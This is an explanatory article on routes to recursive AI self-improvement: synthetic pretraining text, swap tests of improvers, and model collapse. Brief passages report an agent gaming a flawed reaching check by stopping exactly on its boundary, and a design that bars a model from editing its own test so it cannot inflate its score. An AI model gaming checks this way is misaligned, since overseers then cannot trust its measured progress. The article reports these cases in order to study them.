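# Model-generated training data, learned world models and learned optimizers as routes to AI self-improvement

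## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

An AI system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself. Much of this now happens in training, where language models write text and practice problems for later models, grade the answers, simulate environments for agents to practise in, and adjust the settings of training runs. In recursive self-improvement, the improved system must also be better at producing the next improvement. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) described recursive self-improvement as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems" when it announced a workshop on the subject.

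*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement relative to an evaluator, meaning anything that turns a piece of output into a signal of quality. A system can therefore improve according to one evaluator but not another. Some evaluators are verifiers, which are checks that do not rely on a model's judgment, such as a proof checker or the execution of a program. Others are judges, which are models that score output by their own assessment and may be wrong.

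### One step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. In the simplest kind of training, the network produces an output from an input x, and a formula computes the loss, which measures how far that output is from a target y. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Moving every parameter slightly against its gradient therefore lowers the loss.

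A network with a single parameter is enough to see it work. Let the output be θ times x, and let the loss be the squared error. With θ = 1, x = 2 and y = 6, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient raises θ to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. The factor 0.05 is the learning rate, an example of a hyperparameter: a setting that the training run does not itself learn. In general, one step is

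θ ← U(θ, ∇L(θ; x, y))

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and the arrow means "replace the old value with the new one". U is the update rule, or optimizer. In the example U subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam and Muon, two optimizers in common use for large models, also take earlier gradients into account.

Training a language model repeats this step in several phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, x is a stretch of text and y is the word or word fragment that follows it, so the targets come from the text itself. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y. Fine-tuning applies the same step to a smaller, more selective dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

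Reinforcement learning does not need an example answer to copy. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward r, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. A simple version uses the loss −(r − b) log p(output | x), where p is the model's probability for that output and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Minimizing this loss makes outputs with rewards above b more likely. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) credits the DeepSeekMath project with a variant that compares rewards within a group of attempts, so it needs no separate network to estimate values. When the model acts in an environment, the part that chooses actions is called its policy. The policy observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state, which becomes the next input.

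### Four ways into the training step

People, sensors and real environments used to supply most of the inputs to this step, and researchers designed U by hand. AI systems can now take over each part. For generated data, a model writes the text or problems that serve as x, often with a y attached. Automatic labelling supplies y, for example by having a program check an answer or a judge score it. A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state after a given action, so a policy can train without the real environment. A learned optimizer replaces U with an update rule that is itself a trained model.

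Only the learned optimizer changes U in this narrow sense. But a model that writes the training data also affects how good the next model will be, and so does a model that grades the answers. A wider term is useful here. The improver is the whole procedure that turns one version of a system into the next, including its data, its feedback and its update rule. Liu and colleagues write it as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

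where X⁽ᵏ⁾ is version k of whatever is changing, Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the feedback and I⁽ᵏ⁾ is the improver. The superscript on I is the interesting part. If the same improver runs every time, X may get better for many rounds without any recursion. Recursion requires I⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ to be better at its job than I⁽ᵏ⁾, whether through a better U or through better sources of x and y.

### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

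The idea is much older than these methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this paper. Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and all later ones to be made by ultraintelligent machines.

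The argument gives a reason to think that a better successor is possible, but it does not settle how much better each successor would be or what it would cost. If design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the improvements get smaller. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from that worry in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They note that research spending has long brought diminishing returns, and they see sustained self-improvement as a possible way to counter the trend.

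*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines self-improvement formally. A Gödel machine starts with a program p, which consists of a routine for acting in its environment and a proof searcher. Axioms inside p describe the hardware, the initial program, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher generates candidate replacement programs and proofs about them. Once it proves that switching to a candidate now yields higher utility than leaving p unchanged, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

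"Leaving p as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. Taking the first provable gain is therefore not short-sighted. Schmidhuber uses this requirement to prove that each such rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

The price is that the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without proof, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. Srikanth and colleagues note that such proofs are generally impractical, and that later systems put evaluation in their place. One is the subject of *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Zelikman and colleagues. Its improver is a program that takes a measure of success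 û, a piece of code and a language model L, and returns better code. Since the improver is itself code, it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here û measures how well an improver improves solutions to other tasks. The loop changes the program around the language model L but not the model's parameters. An improver can now accept changes that nobody could prove useful, including some that only looked useful when tested.

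### Refinement and recursion

The main distinction in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursion. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended recursion, the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and no fixed external standard remains. They classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers as bounded.

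This definition joins two things that can occur separately, since a system can change its improver while the test stays fixed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. A language model proposes changes to its training data, its parameters and its harness (the software through which it acts). It also revises the policies by which it makes and orders those proposals. It cannot edit the held-out test, the rule for releasing a new version or the record of costs, because it could otherwise raise its score by changing the measurement.

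Self-improvement is recursive if the process that produces the improvements also gets better. A fixed measure of performance makes it possible to tell whether this is happening, and changing the measure along the way is a further complication. Even with a fixed measure, repeated successes can mislead because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a process that keeps producing better agents may use the same update strategy throughout.

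### Five claims that need different evidence

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems. A study can support one claim without providing evidence for or against the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the initial one | A gain on tasks that played no part in selection, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets | A gain on the signal that guided the loop |
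| Accumulation: performance rises over successive rounds | Scores on one fixed outside test at each retained round | An outside test only at the end |
| Repeatability: the loop works again from the same start | At least two full reruns, each with an outside test, and the spread between them | Repeated scoring of one finished system |
| Better improver: the later procedure produces better successors | A swap test with an outside test of the results | A better final system, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
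| Compounding: gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests with a growing advantage, and the total cost | A few successful rounds, or accelerating scores inside the loop |

Even the first claim is easy to get wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze a loop that scores its starting system and then 99 proposals, none of them any better, and accepts a proposal whenever its noisy score beats the best so far. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the i-th score is the highest yet with probability 1/i, so the expected number of accepted proposals is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, about 4.2. With normally distributed errors, the apparent gain averages 2.51 times the standard deviation of the noise. The expected gain is zero when an unbiased grader scores the systems on tasks that weren't used for selection.

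Real loops do not meet these assumptions exactly, because errors on a shared set of tasks tend to be correlated. But the calculation shows why a list of accepted changes is weak evidence.

New tasks do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. A flawed check can be just as harmful. In a robotics experiment by Jiaming Wang that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, changes to the robot's skills had to pass replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot still never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The check on reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

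### The swap test

More data from ordinary runs cannot establish the fourth claim. In an ordinary run, the first improver works on the first system, the second improver works on the second system, and so on, so nobody observes what the second improver would have done with the first system. Suppose two systems both score zero, and any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. An early improver that worked on the first system would look much worse than a later one that worked on the second, although they are equally good.

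Researchers can use a swap test to check whether a later improver is better than an earlier one. They apply each improver to a copy of the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the resulting systems on an external test.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40 on a sealed test. In each round, it writes solutions to 10,000 problems, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest. The procedure stays the same for three rounds, after which the model has scored 50, 57 and 61. The model has improved and its gains have accumulated, but this doesn't show that the improver has improved. The only part of the improver that changed is the model writing the solutions, and the effect of that change can't be separated in this run from the effect of starting each round with a different model. The shrinking gains of 10, 7 and 4 points also don't show that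 the improver got worse, because the model may have become better at writing training data while the remaining problems became harder to learn.

One way to find out is to train two copies of the original model on the same problems with the same computing budget, one using checked solutions from the original model and the other using checked solutions from the round-three model. If the first copy scores 50 and the second 54, the round-three model is the better improver by four points from that starting point. This could still be distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and data that help the original model might do nothing for the round-three model. Repeating the comparison with two copies of the round-three model would test whether the data help it too. The result can depend on the starting system, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask researchers to state whether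 a result concerns one starting system or an average over several.

Researchers have run such tests, with mixed results, though only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran them with matched budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the self-improved program in STOP outperformed its predecessor with GPT-4 as its language model, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or with Mixtral.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an AI research agent discovered through repeated rewriting of its own code could direct further rewriting better than the human-engineered agent that had previously done that job. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The team called the result inconclusive and said more runs would be prohibitively costly. Small differences are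 expensive to detect in this kind of test because each data point requires an entire improvement run.

Tan and colleagues found a clearer difference. After one round of improvement, they made two copies of the resulting system and improved one with the original procedure and the other with the revised procedure, using the same budget for each. Averaged over four benchmarks in coding, science and mathematics, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. This is direct evidence that the revised procedure is better at improving the system, though the comparison covers only one starting point.

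The revised procedure's advantage is not yet evidence of compounding. By the fifth round, the gain per round had fallen to 1.4 points on the branch with the revised procedure and 0.7 on the other, so the advantage per round had shrunk from 2.3 points to 0.7. The later rounds are also not further swap tests, because the two branches held different systems after the first comparison.

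## Can a language model write useful pretraining text for its successor?

Pretraining needs far more text than any later phase, and good text is running short. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, drew their training corpus from a public web collection of about 4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Roughly 80% of that collection was duplicates. After deduplication, cleaning and the removal of long documents, 482 billion tokens remained. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that the computing power available for training has grown much faster than the supply of high-quality text.

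Developers can train a model on the same documents more than once. In earlier experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, four passes over a corpus worked almost as well as fresh text, but returns diminished rapidly after about 40 passes. Developers can also reuse documents by having a language model write new text from them. If better models also wrote better text, each model could provide its successor with better pretraining text than it had itself, and pretraining would become a route to recursive self-improvement.

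### From web pages to textbooks

Most generated pretraining text starts as a web page. In rephrasing, a developer gives a model the page and asks for a clearer version, such as one in the style of Wikipedia. A variant turns the page into questions and answers. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) added tables, tutorials and mathematical word problems with worked solutions. Textbook generation keeps much less of the source. The developer samples keywords from web pages and asks a model to write a chapter about them, with definitions, examples and exercises. Most of the facts must come from the model's parameters, so the model's mistakes end up in the text too.

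WRAP, an early rephrasing method from 2024, made pretraining about three times faster, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of training text. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the generated text, which included polished rephrasings, questions and answers, and textbook chapters. The team trained models on natural text, one kind of generated text, or mixtures of the two, and measured their loss on text held out of training.

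At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook text alone was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbook text overtook web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search over about 400 more models, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%, while small runs did best with less than 5% textbook text.

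Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that unfiltered Common Crawl was the closest match to the test text, so rephrasing doesn't seem to help by making the training text more like the test text. Generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary. They suggest a trade-off between quality and diversity, which would explain why a mixture of web text and generated text works better than either alone.

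The answer also depends on how the models are measured. Niklaus and colleagues scored models on 12 benchmarks instead of using loss. Models trained only on generated word problems scored 15.2, against 13.8 for those trained on the best web corpus they tried. The other three new formats did not beat that corpus on their own, and all four did better when mixed with web text. Much of that improvement was recovered performance on tests of common sense and everyday language. Benchmarks consist largely of questions, so text in a similar format may raise scores without being better training text in general.

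The corpus in *It's All Training* (2026) consists entirely of text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on web text instead gave no valid answers before further training, and afterwards it still scored more than ten points below the model trained on the generated corpus. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on SYNTH, a 2025 release of the corpus, it scored 10.0, well below one trained on web text. These results show that a small model can learn from a fully generated corpus, but they don't settle whether such a corpus is better than web text, because the two teams used different models and tests.

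### Generated text in released models

Developers now use generated text in large quantities. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the project. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, and most of the rest was multilingual text and code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 10.6-trillion-token corpus that includes generated code reviews, rewritten programs and questions about code.

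Some developers get generated text from public datasets. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, which include later versions of Nemotron-CC, for which Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens. The collections also contain natural text.

At least one model has written pretraining text for its own successor. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), models wrote 4.5 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens in the corpus, and the generated share reached 64% in later phases of training. One of those models was Solar Pro 2, an earlier system from the same developer. Other open models also wrote text, so it is hard to isolate what Solar Pro 2 contributed. Measuring how much the generated text helped would require comparing this run with one that had the same budget but no generated text.

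### Distillation and self-improvement

Kang and colleagues used a generator larger than any of the models trained on its text. Some of the gain could therefore be distillation, in which the smaller model learns information from the generator that was not in the original pages.

Roberts and colleagues found a case where this almost certainly happened. They had SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrite educational web pages, then measured what share of rewrites in the training data gave the lowest loss at each computing budget, including the computation used to generate them. The best share rose to 32% at the largest budget for general web text, and to 100% for mathematics and code. SmolLM2 had trained on specialized collections of mathematics and code, which were better sources for those subjects than the web pages. At the largest budget, the loss on mathematics was 1.33 bits per byte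 after training only on natural pages and 0.80 after training only on rewrites. Bits per byte is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text.

Distillation does not necessarily limit the student to the teacher's level. A 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% SmolLM2 rewrites, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources. Its average was slightly worse, at 0.983 bits per byte against 0.972, mainly because it was much weaker on code. A model trained only on natural pages with the same budget scored 1.061.

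*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a finished model from one cycle to help pretrain the next. The finished model rewrites passages of the training text and judges the new model's attempts to continue them. These changes raised factuality by 36% and safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary pretraining. Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested distillation from stronger models, because the student had 1.4 billion parameters and the helpers were a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and another with 120 billion.

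### Generating text from the same corpus

Distillation can be ruled out only if the generator learns solely from the corpus that its successor will use. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining comes close to meeting this condition, and *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) presents it as a way for a model to improve without a stronger teacher. The method starts with a model already pretrained on the corpus in the ordinary way, then proceeds as follows.

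1. **Pair related documents.** An embedding model turns each document into a vector, so that documents on similar subjects have similar vectors. The procedure keeps pairs (d₁, d₂) whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A paper about a neural network might form a pair with a program that implements it.
2. **Learn to write one from the other.** The pretrained model trains further on the pairs, with d₁ as input and d₂ as the target. It maximizes the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁) over all pairs. One d₁ can have several partners, which encourages varied output.
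3. **Generate.** The procedure picks a real document at random and samples a new related document from the tuned model. It repeats this until it has billions of tokens.
4. **Train jointly.** A new model trains from scratch on the real and generated documents together.

The generator gets no prompt specifying what kind of text to write. It produced an essay about espresso machines and beans from a forum post rating coffeehouses in San Diego, and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's from the same post. Both differ from a paraphrase, which would have kept the original reviews.

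Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. The baseline trained only on the real documents, making 20 passes over them. A second comparison model, which they call the oracle, had access to many more unique documents. All three models trained on the same number of tokens.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
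| Unique real text | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Generated text | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Average accuracy of the baseline | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Gain with generated text | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
| Gain of the oracle | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |

In the smaller experiment, the oracle had 20 times more unique text than the baseline, and the generated documents recovered 42% of the oracle's gain. In the larger experiment, they recovered just under half, but the team had only 482 billion unique tokens for the oracle, slightly less than ten times the baseline's supply. A check at a smaller scale suggested that the oracle's limited supply made little difference.

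The larger result looks weaker on other measures. Perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, dropped by 0.53 on one web collection in the smaller experiment, about half the oracle's improvement. In the larger experiment it dropped by 0.02, a sixth of the oracle's improvement. The equal budgets also cover only the final training run, not tuning the generator or producing the text. The procedure also relied on a separate embedding model to choose the pairs.

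Roberts and colleagues studied the same question with rephrasing in a second set of experiments. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text. Since a freshly pretrained model doesn't follow instructions well, they fine-tuned it on 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model. The rewriter then rephrased the original documents to train a new model of the same size. This time the budget included generating the rewrites, but still not pretraining the rewriter.

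At every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original and rewritten text reached a lower loss than any run on the original text alone. Training on the original text alone began to make predictions worse after about three passes. The rewriters were not especially good, with expected win rates below 40% when two judge models compared their output with SmolLM2's. On question answering, the largest model did better with the original text alone at small training budgets, and rewrites helped only beyond the equivalent of six passes.

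### Where the gain can come from

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to rule these gains out. Let S stand for whatever produced the original documents, C for the corpus and G for text that a generator wrote using only C and random numbers. Then

I(S; G) ≤ I(S; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated text cannot contain more information about the world than the corpus did. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, mention this as a common argument against self-improvement through generated text.

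The inequality is correct, but it limits what an ideal learner could infer from the text. A real network with a finite training budget leaves much of the available information unused. For example, a language model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". A document that states "B is A" can therefore teach the network that fact, even though it adds no new information. Yang and colleagues attribute their method's gain to weaknesses of this kind in the transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

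They also give a statistical account of what the generator learns. Suppose that writers begin with a concept c, and that related documents are separate expressions of it. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as independent. Predicting d₂ from d₁ requires something more:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

The model has to infer the likely concept behind the first document and then write another document about it. The generated text then adds that learned connection to the ordinary pretraining data. This is a plausible explanation of the coffeehouse example, but the experiments do not test it directly. Reduced overfitting could also account for part of the gain, because generated documents replaced some repetition, and the smaller run used each real document 12.5 times instead of 20.

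Kim and colleagues studied that second mechanism more closely. They trained 300-million-parameter models on only 200 million tokens of web text and allowed as many passes as were useful. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 32 rephrasings of each document. Mixing these in lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. To express this as an amount of data, the team used a fitted curve on which loss equals 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89, with D in billions of tokens. The equivalent increase in data is then

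((3.55 − 1.89) / (3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

or 1.48 in the paper, which uses unrounded losses.

Joining all the same rephrasings of a document, followed by the original, into one very long "megadoc" raised the figure further, to 1.64. Another kind of megadoc, which splits the original into pieces and inserts generated reasoning that leads from each piece to the next, reached 1.80. Most of the growing advantage came from longer training, since the models could take about five times as many steps before overfitting.

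The team also compared rephrasing with self-distillation, in which a model writes text without any source document and a new model of the same kind trains on it. Self-distillation improved a single model but gave no advantage once the researchers averaged the predictions of many models, a standard way to reduce random errors. With rephrasing, the loss stayed at least 0.12 lower even after averaging, so rephrasing has a benefit that averaging doesn't provide. However, a much stronger outside model wrote the rephrased text in this experiment, so distillation from that model could have contributed to the improvement.

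### Does a better model write better text?

Kim and colleagues regard rephrasing as a form of data augmentation "rather than a self-improvement capability". They compare it to blurring or altering photographs when training an image classifier, which helps the classifier recognize objects under varied conditions. Being better at classifying photographs doesn't make a model better at blurring them. If rephrasing is similar, it can improve the next model without making that model better at writing training text.

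Several studies have examined this with swap tests, which change one part of the improver, the model that generates the text, while keeping the student model and its amount of training text fixed.

| Study | Generators | Student | Effect of a larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better, and worse for polished prose |
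| Niklaus and colleagues | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 1.2 billion parameters | Benchmark score of 13.8 with the smallest, 15.3 at 1 billion and 14.8 with the largest |
| Roberts and colleagues | 550 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, all pretrained on one corpus | 1 billion parameters | A clear gain when rewrites were the only training text, but little in the best mixtures |

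The studies found different minimum useful sizes for the rewriter, perhaps because they used different prompts, models and measurements. In all of them, the benefit of a larger rewriter levels off early. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, switching to the 3-billion-parameter rewriter closed 52% of the gap between a small and a large student when both trained only on rewrites at one budget. With the best mixtures of real and generated text, the switch closed at most 22% of the gap, and in one case it made the student slightly worse.

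A generally more capable model can write worse training text. Niklaus and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter generators on word problems. Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, while SmolLM2 produced a complete solution in only 68% of cases. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text learned more. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, and the researchers attribute its poorer results to this uniformity. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting.

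There are exceptions. A 4-billion-parameter generator outperformed smaller ones on a complicated prompt that required planning before rewriting. In Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, the generator trained on five times more text made factual errors in 8.7% of documents, compared with 15.1% for the other generator, and strayed from the subject in 7.8%, compared with 25.6%. But the student's training data and budget also changed, so the results do not show how much the better text helped.

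Kim and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved itself. Training it repeatedly on a small set of articles raised its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training it on its own rephrasings of the articles raised accuracy by 16.6%. Larger student models benefited more from the same generator's text, but replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one added little. A larger model can therefore learn more from generated text without writing more useful training text.

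The *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* survey describes a possible model that repeatedly finds and rewrites weak parts of its own corpus. None of these experiments completes that loop, because the improved model never writes the next corpus. Having it do so would risk losing diversity over successive generations.

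## What goes wrong when models train on model output?

A model that learns from another model's output can lose part of what the original data contained. Researchers call this model collapse when the loss builds up over successive generations. A model can also pick up unintended traits, sometimes from data that look harmless. Both problems matter for self-improvement because when each model writes training data for the next, errors carry forward along with gains.

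### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) traces model collapse to three kinds of error that compound over generations of models.

The main problem is finite sampling. A generator writes a limited amount of text, and rare content may not appear in it. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of a language. A random sample of a million words has about a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that sample has no evidence that the word exists. If every model reproduced the word frequencies in its sample exactly, lost words could never return, and after enough generations of models only one word would remain. The chance that a particular word is the one that remains equals its original frequency.

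Limited capacity is a second source of error. A single bell curve cannot represent data with two separate peaks, however many samples are available, so it puts probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error arises in the first generation, because each later bell curve can copy the previous one. The third source is imperfect fitting, since training may miss the best parameters even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

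In early collapse, the model loses information about rare content, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

### The Gaussian case

The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is simple enough to work out exactly. Draw n numbers from a Gaussian with variance σ², then fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean x̄:

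σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̄)²

The sample mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so this estimate is slightly too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². If each generation draws n numbers from the previous fit and refits, the expected variance after k generations is

E[σₖ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ₀²

With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, about 99% remains.

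Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Rises and falls of the same percentage don't cancel, since a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the starting value. The variance therefore shrinks in almost every sequence of models, while in a few rare ones it grows enough to keep the average constant. The mean also drifts, because each refit adds a new sampling error and nothing corrects the earlier ones, so a typical sequence ends with a narrow distribution centered away from the original mean.

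The process is slow when samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that a Gaussian's standard deviation takes roughly n generations to fall to zero, where n is the number of samples in each generation. The time it takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. These simple cases leave out the other two sources of error, so we can't use them to predict how fast a language model would degrade.

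### Early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set, producing a dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on for nine generations.

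Training on generated text with none of the original text kept raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the original fine-tuned model continued with a passage on church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

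More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, but there was also more text that the original model would almost never have produced. The models generated their continuations by beam search, which looks for high-probability text and so narrows the output more than random sampling would. The experiment therefore does not isolate the sampling error in the Gaussian calculation. Repetition was not the whole explanation, since discouraging it made perplexity worse.

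Alemohammad and colleagues studied similar loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023 and published in 2024. They compared training on generated data alone, generated data plus a fixed real dataset, and generated data plus fresh real data in each generation. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarizes their finding that quality or diversity declines unless each generation receives enough fresh real data. They named this effect Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which cattle catch by eating the remains of other cattle.

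### Replacing data or adding to it

Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping it makes a difference. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as the original. In one series of models, they replaced the old dataset with the new one. In the other, they added the new dataset to the original stories and everything earlier models had written.

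When new data replaced old, the loss on held-out stories rose over the generations, and the tenth model in the 9-million-parameter series wrote sentences like "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Later models in the accumulating series had more data and took more training steps, so the team also ran a series in which each model trained only on its predecessor's output but got more of it each time. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which means that keeping the original data helped beyond making the dataset larger.

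Models that generate molecular shapes behaved the same way over eight generations. Image models trained on faces were a partial exception, since their error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Each model fits a line, or its equivalent in d dimensions, to T examples, and then labels the same inputs for the next model with added noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error again, so the total after n generations is n times as large. If datasets accumulate, the labels from generation i make up only 1/i of the training set when they first enter it. Their noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and squaring the shift gives an error of 1/i². The total is then

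σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

| Training data for generation i | Error after 10 generations, relative to the first model | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| T examples from the latest model | 10 | Grows in proportion to the number of generations |
| i × T examples from the latest model | 2.9 | Grows without limit, but only logarithmically |
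| The original T examples and all generated ones | 1.55 | Stays below 1.65 |

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the disorder, in which performance levels off below that of the first model, and preventing it, in which later models are at least as good as the first. The regression with accumulating data only mitigates the disorder, since its error is bounded but remains higher than the first model's. Self-improvement requires later models to be better than the first.

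### Strong model collapse

The bound for accumulated data does not rule out lasting harm from a poor generator. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single model that trains on a mixture of real and generated examples. The generated examples follow a somewhat wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong it is. In linear regression with n examples in total, of which a share p is generated, the test error is approximately

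σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first error term but not the second. Unless the share of generated data shrinks toward zero, the error levels off above the level real data alone would reach. The team calls this strong model collapse and points out that even 1% generated data can cause it.

The formula also shows that the effect can be small. When 1% of the data is bad, the second term is 0.0001c². If σ² and c² are both 1, it becomes the larger term only above 10,000 examples per parameter. When 10% is bad, the threshold is 100 examples per parameter. A small share of bad data therefore limits what further scaling can achieve, but the limit may matter only when there are many examples per parameter.

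This result and the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues are compatible because they hold different things fixed. In the accumulating regression, generated labels are wrong only because earlier models were trained on a limited number of examples, so the errors shrink as T grows. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the generator's error fixed while the training set grows. They also count error that levels off above the ideal as "collapse", while Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve the term for error that keeps growing.

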